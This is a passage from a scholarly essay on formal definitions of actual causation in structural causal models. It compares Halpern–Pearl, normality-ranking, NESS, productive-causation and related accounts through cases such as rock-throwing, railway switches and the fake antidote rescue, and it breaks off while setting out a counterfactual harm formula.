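In the ranch vote of Glymour and colleagues, three people voted to stay, and every version counted them as causes, or parts of causes, of the round-up. Halpern adds a variable for each of the three voting rules. M₁ is the first two voters' choice if they agree, and otherwise 2. M₂ is the first person's vote if the other four all vote the other way, and otherwise 2. M₃ is the majority's choice. The outcome is the first of M₁, M₂ and M₃ that isn't 2. The votes were 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so M₁ = 1, M₂ = 2 and M₃ = 0.

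In this model, the second vote is a cause by itself even under the modified definition. If we change it to 0 and hold M₂ at 2, the first two voters no longer agree, the second rule does not apply, and the majority keeps everyone by the campfire. Without M₂ in the model, the second vote could only be part of a joint cause, because reversing it alone let the first voter decide under the second rule. The votes to stay are no longer part of any cause. Reversing them leaves M₁ at 1, and AC3 rules out a joint cause with the second vote because that vote now makes a difference without them. The older definitions give the same verdicts for this model.

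In Halpern's second story, the round-up goes ahead in either of two cases:

- the first person votes for it, unless the second votes against and exactly one of the last three votes for
- the first person votes against it, but the second and exactly two of the last three vote for

This gives the same outcome as before for all 32 combinations of votes. But the last three votes now matter to how the rule works, and if we add variables for these two cases instead, all five votes are causes under the updated definition. So we cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether somebody who voted to stay helped cause the round-up.

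This may be a fact about the ranch or only about how we describe it. Halpern, who thanks Hitchcock for the point, answers that adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it. Setting M₁ to 2 means that nobody applies the first rule even though the first two voters agree. If the ranch has a written procedure, we can find out which rules it contains and what would happen if somebody forgot one. If there is no procedure beyond a table of outcomes, I see nothing that makes one set of variables the right one, and the verdict then depends on how we choose to describe the ranch.

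Even the but-for test depends on the choice of variables. In another of Hall's examples, as Halpern retells it, Alice reports which party Betty supports and David reports which party Edward supports. Both reports are "Democrat" (A = 1, D = 1), and a clerk records them as B = A and E = D, so David's report has no effect on Betty's record. If we replace A with a variable X that is 1 when the two reports agree and 0 otherwise, no information is lost, because we can still work out A from X and D. The equation for Betty's record becomes "B = 1 if X = D, and 0 otherwise". Changing D to 0 while leaving X at 1 now changes B to 0, which makes David's report about Edward a but-for cause of what the clerk records about Betty.

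Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies with a story in which the result is right. In this story, Xavier hears from Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward support the same party, and the clerk works out Betty's preference from that and David's report, without anyone asking Betty. We could tell the two stories apart by bribing David to give a false report and seeing whether Betty's record changes. This reply is a stronger defence than the one for the ranch vote, because the models predict different results for an experiment we could run without first deciding what the rules are.

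### The antidote in unpoisoned coffee

Adding variables does not always help, and some authors have added information of a different sort. An assassin has a lethal poison but at the last minute decides not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock took the case from Hiddleston, and philosophers know it as bogus prevention. Let P be 1 if there is poison, B be 1 if there is antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives:

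V = max(1 − P, B), with P = 0 and B = 1

This example has the same structure as the forest fire, with "no poison" in place of the lightning and "antidote" in place of the dropped match. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Under the modified definition, it is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Yet people who readily say that the match caused the fire will not say that the antidote saved anyone.

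Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, conclude that the equations are not enough and add a normality ranking of worlds. A world is a complete assignment of values to the variables that have equations, and it may break those equations. The notation s ⪰ t means that world s is at least as normal as world t. Clause (a) then also requires the world that results from X ← x′ and W ← w to be at least as normal as the actual one. Two worlds can be incomparable, and a witness that is incomparable with the actual world does not count. As a rough guide, if one world has more typical values than another for some variables and less typical values for none, it is more normal. If each is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

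Suppose people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. The antidote makes the actual world atypical, and the poison makes the witness atypical. The two worlds are incomparable in normality, so the witness does not count and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either, but Halpern and Hitchcock do not find that especially counterintuitive.

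Allowing worlds to be incomparable matters here. In their earlier paper, Halpern and Hitchcock gave every world a number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds: 0 for plain coffee, 1 for coffee with either poison or antidote, and 2 for coffee with both. A witness counted if its number was no higher than that of the actual world. The antidote's witness and the actual world both have rank 1, so the witness counts, although Halpern and Hitchcock wrote that it was excluded. To exclude it, they would have had to rank coffee with poison as less normal than coffee with antidote, an ordering that the 2013 paper says "does not seem so natural".

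Halpern and Hitchcock also give a solution that doesn't use normality, and they call it arguably preferable. It adds a variable N for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, with N = min(P, B) and V = max(1 − P, N). The actual value of N was 0. In the witness there is poison, so when clause (b) restores N to 0 the victim dies, and the antidote is not a cause even under the original definition. N seems as fair an addition as the variable for B's firing the gun, since a chemist could test whether the poison had been neutralized.

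### Where the ranking has to do the work

The extra variable does not help in a variant by Hitchcock. The assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. So P = B, and the antidote neutralizes the poison. If we hold P at 1 and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival under all three versions, although it only removed a danger that it had created. Halpern concedes that no version can handle this case without normality.

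The witness is a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee although there is no antidote, which contradicts the story. Halpern and Hitchcock can exclude this world as abnormal because they assume that variables typically obey their equations. The same assumption excludes the witness in Hall's railway model, a world in which the train does not take the left track although the switch sends it there.

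If Q = 1 − P stands for "no poison", the equations become Q = 1 − B and V = max(B, Q). This is again the pattern of Billy waiting to throw, with the absence of poison as the backup that would have kept the victim alive. Preemption, Hall's switch and the fake rescue therefore share their structure, and only the ranking distinguishes Suzy's throw, which is a cause, from the flip and the antidote, which are not.

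Under the older definitions, adding a variable for whether Billy is ready to throw allows a witness in which Suzy does not throw and Billy was never ready. This witness breaks no equation and is at least as normal as what happened. The modified definition does not allow it, because Billy was in fact ready. The only witness left is one in which Billy is ready, sees that Suzy does not throw, and does nothing. The version where both children throw has the same difficulty, since the modified definition requires a witness in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses. So does the ranch vote, where we had to keep the second rule from applying when it should have.

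If breaking an equation is enough to exclude the fake rescue, it seems enough to exclude these witnesses too, and then Suzy's throw is not a cause. A modeller can claim a special reason for ranking them higher, but that reason would need support beyond the wish to count Suzy's throw as a cause. Halpern says that the normality extension applies to the modified definition without change, and formally it does. But the modified definition relies on worlds that break equations far more than its predecessors do, so excluding those worlds would change more of its verdicts.

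Schumacher found a case where the ranking does not exclude enough. In the model with "left blocked" and "right blocked", the flip counts as a cause of the arrival under the older definitions only because of a witness with a blocked left track. The ranking excludes that witness because blocked tracks are abnormal. But suppose that both tracks are blocked and the train does not arrive. Under the older definitions, the flip is a cause of the train's not arriving, because it would have made a difference if the left track had been clear. The ranking keeps this witness because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. Halpern replies that the flip is not a cause under the modified definition. It is still part of a cause, though, and the ranking cannot remove it, because the witness for the joint cause also has a clear left track.

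### What people say when asked

Normality also has experimental support. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a philosophy department's receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both typically do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Each participant rated one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

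The problem arises only if the professor and the assistant both take a pen, so each act is a but-for cause and all three definitions count both as causes. How common the behaviour is cannot explain the difference either, since professors and assistants both usually take pens. The two acts differ because the rule forbids only the professor's. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the result by grading causes rather than just accepting or rejecting them. One event is a better cause than another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's. A world in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than one in which the assistant forgoes a permitted pen, so the professor's act is the better cause.

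Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7, and also tried a version in which the professor was allowed to take pens. In the table, I added 4 to Knobe and Fraser's averages to put them on the same scale.

| Experiment | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professor breaks the rule | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor breaks the rule | 4.05 | 2.51 |
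| Sytsma and colleagues, both may take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The effect has the same direction in both studies, but the gap fell from 3.4 points to about 1.5. Halpern and Hitchcock report that the smaller gap is still statistically significant, though they do not give sample sizes. In the repeat, the average for the rule-breaking professor was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so participants as a group did not agree that he caused the problem, but only disagreed less than they did about the assistant. The last row shows that the assistant's rating rose by a point although the assistant's behaviour had not changed, which suggests that people judge causes partly by comparing them with each other.

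Halpern and Hitchcock also cite a study by Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which found that people with different views on abortion judged the cause of a miscarriage differently. Another, by Hitchcock and Knobe, found that people's causal judgments about a machine depend on whether a part is working as it should. Researchers still dispute whether rules or frequencies count for more when the two conflict.

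These results have little bearing on the textbook cases. The pen experiment concerns two but-for causes, on which the definitions agree, and it does not show how many people would deny that the engineer's flip caused the arrival. Halpern and Hitchcock write that "most people" would not call the antidote in unpoisoned coffee a cause, and that most people, "although by no means all", would say the same of the fake rescue. They cite no survey for either claim. I would therefore give the fake rescue less weight as a counterexample than its place in the literature suggests.

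### Can a ranking rescue any definition?

Philosophers disagree about omissions. In one example, a homeowner is away during hot weather, a neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them. Halpern and Hitchcock show that their framework can represent four published views of the neighbour's omission. All four use the same equation and differ only in how they rank three worlds: the actual one, one with cool weather, and one in which the neighbour waters the flowers.

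| View | Ranking | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | cool weather, then actual, then watering | no |
| Omissions have secondary status (Dowe, Hall) | cool weather, then watering, which is at least as normal as actual | yes, but a weaker one than the heat |
| Omissions are causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | cool weather and watering about equal | yes, and so is every other neighbour's |
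| It depends on what the neighbour ought to do (McGrath) | watering at least as normal as actual only if the neighbour ought to water | only if the neighbour ought to have watered |

They present this as an advantage because it shows where the disagreement lies, but it also means that the framework itself gives no answer. Halpern and Hitchcock had already conceded that a modeller can make any claim of causation false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. In the master's thesis *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) objects that normality rankings predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgments are firm, and that they have counterexamples of their own. Nappo concludes that no theory built on structural equations can be a complete account of causal claims.

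A normality ranking can help a definition that counts too many causes but not one that misses causes, so the complaint that normality can rescue any definition is only half right. A ranking can exclude witnesses but cannot supply new ones, so it can never make a single event a cause if it was not one before. For example, the modified definition leaves out the obedient follower who fired at the same moment as the gang leader, and no ranking can make the follower's shot a cause.

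A ranking of worlds is more convincing when it has a source outside the case in dispute. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy but forgets to treat him. Billy would have recovered if any of the 100 had treated him, so every doctor's omission is a but-for cause of his staying ill. Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 1 to worlds where the assigned doctor treats him, rank 2 to those where nobody does, and rank 3 to those where some other doctor does. The actual world has rank 2, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. These ranks come from the hospital's assignments. Legal standards can serve as a similar source. If a seat belt below the legal standard breaks in a fatal crash, a court could judge the belt a cause of the death, but if a belt that met the standard breaks under extreme force, the blame falls on the circumstances of the accident.

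In Livengood's example, Jack, who normally votes Republican, and Jill, who normally votes Democratic, both stay at home while a Republican wins their district by a huge margin. Under the updated definition, both abstentions are causes of the victory, because either could have tipped the result if enough Republican voters had switched sides. Halpern suggests that normality can separate them, since a Democratic vote would be abnormal for Jack but normal for Jill. But Jill's witness also requires many Republicans to vote Democratic, which is abnormal too. The normality ranking gives the desired answer only if we apply it to Jack and Jill and ignore the other voters.

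A more basic objection is that none of this belongs in a definition of causation. David Lewis wrote that he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which we single out one cause from many, and Hall thinks that a complete list of a fire's causes must include the oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that only the equations need to be objective, and Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we judge actual causes to pick out what we should correct next time. On that view, rules and duties can reasonably affect the judgment, but a modeller has to defend the ranking as well as the equations.

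### Checks a modeller can run

Some faults in a choice of variables can be found before asking what caused what. Every combination of values should describe something possible, so a model should not have separate variables for "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly". The values of a single variable should exclude each other. If one variable is 1 when Suzy's rock hits and 0 when Billy's does, it cannot represent both rocks hitting or neither, and Suzy's throw then does not qualify as a cause.

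The range of values each variable can take also needs checking. In an example from Jonathan Schaffer, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher rank when orders conflict. If the only possible values are "march" and "no order", the orders can never conflict, and the model cannot represent the major's higher rank. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value for any other order.

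If the model uses a ranking, the modeller should be able to state it without knowing the verdict. In the pen experiment, the department's policy makes this easy. If the only rule were "don't cause problems", this would be impossible, because the modeller would have to know who caused the problem to know who broke the rule.

The most demanding check is to add variables and see whether the verdict changes. The added variables must not change the story, as they would if we made Billy's late throw a cause by giving it a second route to the bottle that does not depend on whether his rock hits. Halpern requires the new model to be a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that however we set all the old variables but one, the remaining one must take the same value in both models. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest looking for variables that open a new path between cause and outcome. A variable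 for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire only lengthens an existing path, so they would not expect it to matter. The variables for whose rock hits added a path from Suzy's throw through Billy's miss, which changed the verdict on Billy.

Halpern proves that, under the updated definition, the answer can switch between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often as we add variables, even if every extension is conservative. This requires some of the new variables to take abnormal values. He also shows that, under suitable normality assumptions, an extra variable can change "cause" to "not a cause" but not the reverse. A modeller who accepts those assumptions can treat "not a cause" as final, but a new variable could still overturn a verdict of "cause". *Causation, Production, and Dependence* instead develops a theory on which causation should not vary from model to model,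 though every model must still specify which values are defaults.

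## Definitions proposed to replace Halpern and Pearl's

Philosophers distinguish dependence from production. An outcome depends on an event if it would not have happened without the event. An event produces an outcome if its influence reaches the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have, her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw.

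All three Halpern–Pearl definitions test whether the effect depends on the candidate cause while some variables are held fixed. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) attributes the definitions' trouble with switches to this test. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and this affects only its route. If the left-hand track is held empty, the train's arrival depends on the flip. Most of the rival definitions add a test for whether the cause produced the effect, and their proponents then have to decide how much dependence to keep.

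### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

One test for production comes from the law. Hart and Honoré described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that is sufficient for the outcome, but not sufficient without that event. In the forest fire, where either the lightning or the match was enough, the lightning is a sufficient set by itself, and removing it leaves an empty set, which isn't sufficient. So the lightning is a cause, and so is the match, and we don't have to consider what would have happened without either of them.

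The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) asks whether a set of events sufficient for Pamela's death by poison must include her lack of immunity to it. The NESS test does not settle this, but a structural equation does. In Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens's version, a set of values is sufficient for a variable's value if the variable's equation yields that value whatever values the other variables take. Pamela's lack of immunity belongs in the set only if the modeller made it a variable. One event NESS-causes another if they are connected by a chain of steps that each meet the test under this definition of sufficiency.

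A chain of this kind is easy to find, so the test counts too much as a cause. The flip is sufficient for the train's being on the right-hand track, which is sufficient for its arrival. In 2018 Beckers and Vennekens therefore added a condition about the alternative. X = x is a cause of Y = y if:

- X = x NESS-causes Y = y, and
- for some other value x′, if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have NESS-caused Y = y.

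If the engineer had left the switch alone, that would have sent the train down the left-hand track and so produced the arrival, which means the flip is not a cause. The same reasoning wrongly rules out Suzy's throw as a cause. If she had not thrown, a chain would have led from her not throwing, through Billy's hit, to the broken bottle.

This is Lee and Bareinboim's restatement of the definition, and the original may do better. Beckers mentions in *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?* that the 2018 version also used timing information, which standard causal models lack. An earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens, explained in their *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014), shows how timing can help. It ignores any process that takes place after the effect, including Billy's late rock.

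Beckers later proposed a definition that does not rely on timing, in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). It requires that X = x NESS-cause Y = y along some path, and that X = x′ would not have done so along that path or any part of it. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle through her rock. Her not throwing would have broken it through Billy's rock, which is a different path, so her throw is a cause. But the engineer's two options also use different paths, one for each track, so the definition handles preemption but again wrongly counts the flip as a cause.

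He can reply that the loss depends on the model. If Hall's variables misrepresent a railway switch, as Halpern and Hitchcock hold, it is not a flaw in a definition that it gives the same answer for that model of the switch as for preemption.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, doubts that test cases can settle which definition is right, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. He starts from the NESS idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and combines six ways of making "sufficient" precise with two readings of "necessary". One of the twelve resulting definitions is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, which gives the modified definition some support that does not depend on test cases. The original and updated definitions don't get this support, because their witnesses can include events that never happened, which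 a NESS set cannot include. Beckers still uses examples, mostly Halpern and Pearl's own, to choose among the twelve.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim, of Columbia University, published their definition as a technical report in May 2026. They claim that it is the first one within the standard framework to get switches, preemption and overdetermination all right. X = x is a cause of Y = y if, for some other value x′ and some witness W, three conditions hold:

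- C1 (dependence): if we set X to x′ and the variables in W to chosen values, Y is no longer y, and we could not have changed Y by intervening on only some of these variables. W may include only variables that would keep their actual values if X changed to x′, but we may then set them to any value.
- C2 (production): a path of arrows leads from X to Y, and every variable along the way changes under this intervention and is itself a cause of Y = y.
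- C3 (asymmetry): if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met C1 and C2.

We can try this on the railway model with variables for whether each track is clear. The engineer flips the switch (F = 1), both tracks are clear (L = 1 and R = 1), and the train arrives on the right (A = 1).

C1 holds because the train does not arrive if we undo the flip and block the left track. Neither change alone would have stopped it, and L may be in the witness because the flip does not affect L. C2 holds because F appears directly in the equation for A, so there are no intermediate variables to check. C3 fails because not flipping would also have met C1 and C2. Suppose the engineer had not flipped the switch and the train had arrived on the left track. Flipping the switch and blocking the right track would then have stopped the train, and neither change alone would have been enough. The flip is therefore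 not a cause.

The same steps rule out the flip as a cause in Schumacher's version, where both tracks are blocked. They also rule it out in Hall's model, where both track variables change with the flip, so neither can be in the witness and C1 fails.

This result, however, depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the model has a variable for whether the left track is clear but assumes that the right one always is. The equation becomes A = max(F, L), which has the same form as the equation for the forest fire. C1 and C2 hold as before. But if the engineer had not flipped the switch, no witness could make the arrival depend on not flipping it, because the train always gets through on the right. So C3 now holds too, and the flip is a cause.

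Lee and Bareinboim prove a limited kind of stability. If a two-valued candidate cause has a direct arrow to the outcome, and its alternative already meets the conditions that defeat the candidate under C3, adding variables cannot make the candidate a cause again as long as the direct arrow remains. This rules out the endless alternation that Halpern found for the updated definition. It is still unknown whether verdicts are stable in general.

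They also explain why nobody had managed to separate preemption from switching. Suppose Billy would have thrown if Suzy had not. If the model leaves out everything between her throw and the bottle, the equation is BS = max(ST, 1 − ST), which is always 1. A switch without its intermediate steps has the same equation, so any definition that doesn't count switches as causes can't count Suzy's throw as one either. This holds only if the model has no variable for Billy's readiness to throw. Adding one, BR, changes the equation to BS = max(ST, BR), which has the same form as the equation in the forest fire example, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

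### Six cases instead of three

Lee and Bareinboim's main table has three cases: a switch, preemption with a late rock, and overdetermination. Productive causation gets all three right. The Beckers–Vennekens definition gets the preemption case wrong, and the Halpern–Pearl and counterfactual NESS definitions get the switch wrong. But Lee and Bareinboim chose both the cases and the verdicts that count as right. The table below adds three stories discussed earlier.

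| Candidate cause | Usual judgment | Modified | Beckers–Vennekens | Counterfactual NESS | Productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's flip (Hall's model) | no | cause | no | cause | no |
| Suzy's throw; Billy's rock arrives late | cause | cause | no | cause | cause |
| Lightning, when the match was enough | cause | part of a cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Suzy's throw; Billy waits, ready to throw | cause | cause | no | cause | no |
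| The obedient follower's shot | cause | no | cause | cause | no |
| The antidote in the fake rescue | no | cause | no | cause | no |

Each of the three rival definitions now gets four of the six cases right, but no two get the same four right. Each gives the same answer for the flip, the waiting Billy and the fake rescue because these three cases share a structure.

Lee and Bareinboim know that Suzy's throw does not count as a cause under their definition when Billy waits, and they suggest two remedies. One is to let the outcome record who broke the bottle, which Halpern and Pearl had said borders on cheating. Lee and Bareinboim make a better case for it with a file server that receives a file from Alice and then one from Bob. Depending on its settings, the server keeps Alice's file, Bob's or both, and the causes of what it holds are the corresponding requests. Recording whose file is on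 the server is not cheating. If the outcome records only whether there is a file, the case is one of overdetermination, and both requests are causes under every setting.

The other remedy borrows a legal doctrine, *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act breaks a causal chain. The modeller marks Billy as an actor, cuts the arrow from Suzy's throw to his decision, and fixes that decision at what it actually was, which was not to throw. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. But the assassin in the fake rescue also acts voluntarily, and fixing his decision in the same way makes the antidote a cause of the survival. To get the usual answer in both stories, the modeller would have to treat Billy as an actor and the assassin as a mechanism.

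Rosenberg and Glymour objected to the verdict that the follower's shot is not a cause of the victim's death, but Lee and Bareinboim count the same verdict as a success in another example. They describe a controller that is on (X₁ = 1), a relay that inverts its signal (X₂ = 1 − X₁), and a device that runs only if the controller is off and the relay fires. The device is not running. They find it intuitive that the relay's silence is not a cause of this, since the relay merely follows the controller, and they criticise the Beckers–Vennekens and counterfactual NESS definitions for counting it as one. If we read "controller on" as the leader's shot, "relay silent" as the follower's and "device not running" as the victim's death, the equations are the same as in the murder example. Adding a separate variable for the leader's order makes the follower's shot a cause under productive causation, but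 the verdict then again depends on the modeller's choice of variables.

The definition does have the practical advantage of being quick to check in some models. Lee and Bareinboim give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables, provided that the number of arrows into any variable and the length of the longest path both have fixed limits. On random models with 20 variables and at most three arrows into each, it typically took less than a second. Their implementations of the modified, Beckers–Vennekens and counterfactual NESS definitions exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. For models without such limits, they show only that the problem is in PSPACE, a class that may contain much harder problems than checking the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

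### Seven definitions in seven papers

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther start from a complete list of what happened and delete facts until the equations and the remaining facts no longer settle whether the possible cause or the effect occurred. They then suppose that the possible cause did not occur, and count it as a genuine cause if the effect is then absent. In the rock-throwing story, we can delete everything except the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. If Suzy did not throw, then neither rock hit and the bottle is whole, so her throw is a cause. In Hall's switch example, the equations guarantee the train's arrival even if we delete every fact, so no suitable list exists and the flip is not a cause.

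Beckers found a counterexample that does not depend on intuitions about hard cases. He again holds fixed only the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and supposes that Suzy did not throw. Nothing would then have been in the way of Billy's rock, so Billy cannot have thrown either. The definition therefore counts Suzy's throw as a cause of Billy's throw, even though no arrow leads from one to the other and the children acted independently.

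The mistake comes from reasoning backwards from the missing hit to the missing throw, which an intervention in a standard causal model never allows. Beckers considers two ways to prevent it. The first is to delete all facts about what lies downstream of the cause when we suppose the cause away. This removes the fact about Billy's rock, so Suzy's throw no longer causes Billy's, but it no longer causes the shattering either. The second is to require that the reduced list leave open whether the cause and the effect go together. This excludes the unwanted case and keeps the shattering, but it fails when the effect copies the cause (e = c), because the two then always go together. Beckers concludes that the definition is beyond repair, but it seems to me that he has shown only that the two obvious repairs fail, not that no other repair exists.

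Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, challenges all seven definitions of causation that Andreas and Günther published in seven papers between 2020 and 2025. Andreas and Günther sorted these definitions into three competing types. A counterfactual account depends on whether the effect would also have failed to occur if the cause had not occurred. A factual account depends on whether the effect follows when we start with no assumption about whether either occurred and then suppose that the cause did. A regularity account depends on whether the cause belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws.

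Beckers proves that their 2025 definition, which they call factual, agrees in every model with a regularity definition they published in 2024 and with a counterfactual version of his own. The main step of the proof is that leaving the effect open amounts to requiring that it not follow without the cause. The definition already requires that the effect follow if the cause happened, so if it also followed when the cause did not happen, it would follow either way and would not have been open to begin with.

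Beckers admits that two definitions can agree on every case and still differ in what they treat as fundamental. He replies that Andreas and Günther support the factual type of definition by citing its verdicts, and that a counterfactual definition with the same verdicts removes that support.

Beckers also objects that they changed their explanation of how preemption differs from switching. In their early papers, the difference lay in the structure of the model. Since 2024 they have relied, for some versions of the switch, on a deviance condition, which works much like normality and requires the facts we delete to be more deviant than their opposites. Beckers tests this condition with two stories that have the same equations. In one, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the other, a trainee surgeon saves the victim while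 a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The supervising assassin's readiness breaks a moral norm, so we may delete it, and the trainee's shot counts as a cause of the death. But we may not delete the supervising surgeon's readiness, because it is proper, so the trainee surgeon doesn't count as having caused the victim's survival.

Beckers's own definitions also differ on the switch, which is not a cause under his 2018 definition but is one under his later counterfactual NESS definition. This criticism weakens his case less, because he does not offer verdicts on such examples as his main evidence.

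### Other frameworks, and more than one concept

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from the purpose of actual causation claims rather than from test cases. He says these claims help people communicate and learn causal models efficiently. His models are nondeterministic, so an equation can allow several values. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some simplified version of the model. Lee and Bareinboim show that, under this definition, flipping a switch to send a train onto the right-hand track counts as a cause of its arrival, even though the left-hand track also leads there. If we drop the arrow from the left-hand track to the arrival, a train that is not on the right-hand track may or may not arrive, so its certain arrival depends on the flip. This is not a refutation by Beckers's standards, but it leaves open how one would find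 out that his definition was wrong.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) keeps the modified definition but drops the structural equations. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false. A minimality condition like AC3 also applies. The definition works in any framework that can evaluate counterfactuals, and it allows causes that the older definitions cannot express, such as somebody's belief that a vaccine works.

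Which events count as causes depends on what kind of statement C may be. If C can only be a list of events that happened, the definition agrees with the modified one in causal models. If C can be an "or" statement, we can choose "Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's did not", which is true because Billy's did not. Halpern and Pass's rule for such statements in causal models lets us make it true by having both rocks miss, and Billy's late throw then counts as a cause. With no limit on "or" statements, every true statement is a cause of every other true statement.

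Halpern and Pass use an example to show an advantage and a drawback of this choice. Bob could defuse a bomb by entering a secret 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have stayed and entered the right code. Under Halpern and Pass's definition, applied to the philosophers' models of nearest possible worlds and without "or" statements, the verdict depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. If he did not know the code, running away was not a cause, which seems more reasonable. But if the code has a single digit, they think the modified definition arguably gives the better answer.

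*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) changes the treatment of counterfactuals but does not define actual causation. In a structural causal model, the actual and imagined worlds share all their background factors, whereas Park and colleagues let the modeller decide how much they share. Suppose Billy's mood leads him to throw on three days out of ten, and today both he and Suzy threw. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would certainly have broken if the worlds share Billy's mood, but would have had a 0.3 chance of breaking if they share nothing. The modeller would therefore have to decide what the worlds share before applying even the but-for test.

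A pluralist would say that it is a mistake to search for a single definition of causation. Lee and Bareinboim attribute to Hall the view that dependence and production are distinct concepts and that an adequate theory has to account for both. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The destruction depends on the fighter's shot, but nothing passes from the shot to the destruction. A pluralist can say this without deciding whether the shot was "really" a cause.

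Pluralism does not resolve the switch example. The arrival does not depend on the flip, but under the NESS test a chain leads from the flip to the arrival, so a pluralist still needs an account of production that excludes the flip. Pluralism also leaves open which concept a court should use when a shot, like the follower's, helped to produce a death that did not depend on it.

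## Measuring harm against a default action

Determining who was harmed, and how much, requires a measure of well-being and a baseline to compare it with, as well as a definition of causing. On the counterfactual comparative account, the best-known philosophical definition of harm, an act harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. This applies the but-for test to well-being rather than to a single outcome, and it has the same problem with preemption.

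In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the account into a formula on a structural causal model. They preferred it to accounts that define harm as putting someone in a bad state, such as pain or disease. For example, stealing half of a lottery winner's prize harms the winner but still leaves them rich.

### The formula

Let A be the agent's action, Y the outcome, and X the context, which is everything in the model that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. U(a, x, y) is the utility of the person affected, which may differ from the agent's goal. The default action ā replaces "without it" in the philosophers' account, because doing nothing is not always the right comparison. The default might be a placebo when assessing a new drug, or the standard treatment when assessing a negligent doctor.

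Write Y_ā for the outcome under the intervention A ← ā. If the agent did a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have led to. The probabilities come from Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction, with A ← ā as the intervention. Because of the maximum with 0, only outcomes in which the person would have been better off count towards harm. The formula for benefit, b(a, x, y), is the same with the two utilities swapped. The expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, E[h | a, x], is the average of h over the outcomes the action might have.

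Harm and benefit are related by an identity. In any one setting, let u be the person's utility under action a and v her utility under the default. Her benefit is max{0, u − v} and her harm is max{0, v − u}. At least one of these is 0, and benefit minus harm is always u − v. Averaging over settings gives

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

so the gain in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It follows that an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to harm as such, because adding the same amount to harm and to benefit leaves the gain unchanged.

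### Two treatments

Half of the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

Richens and colleagues model this with three independent background factors. A patient is robust with probability 0.5, resistant to treatment 1 with probability 0.4, and allergic to treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Untreated patients recover if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 recover if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 recover if they are not allergic. Utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. For treatment 2 there are four kinds of patient:

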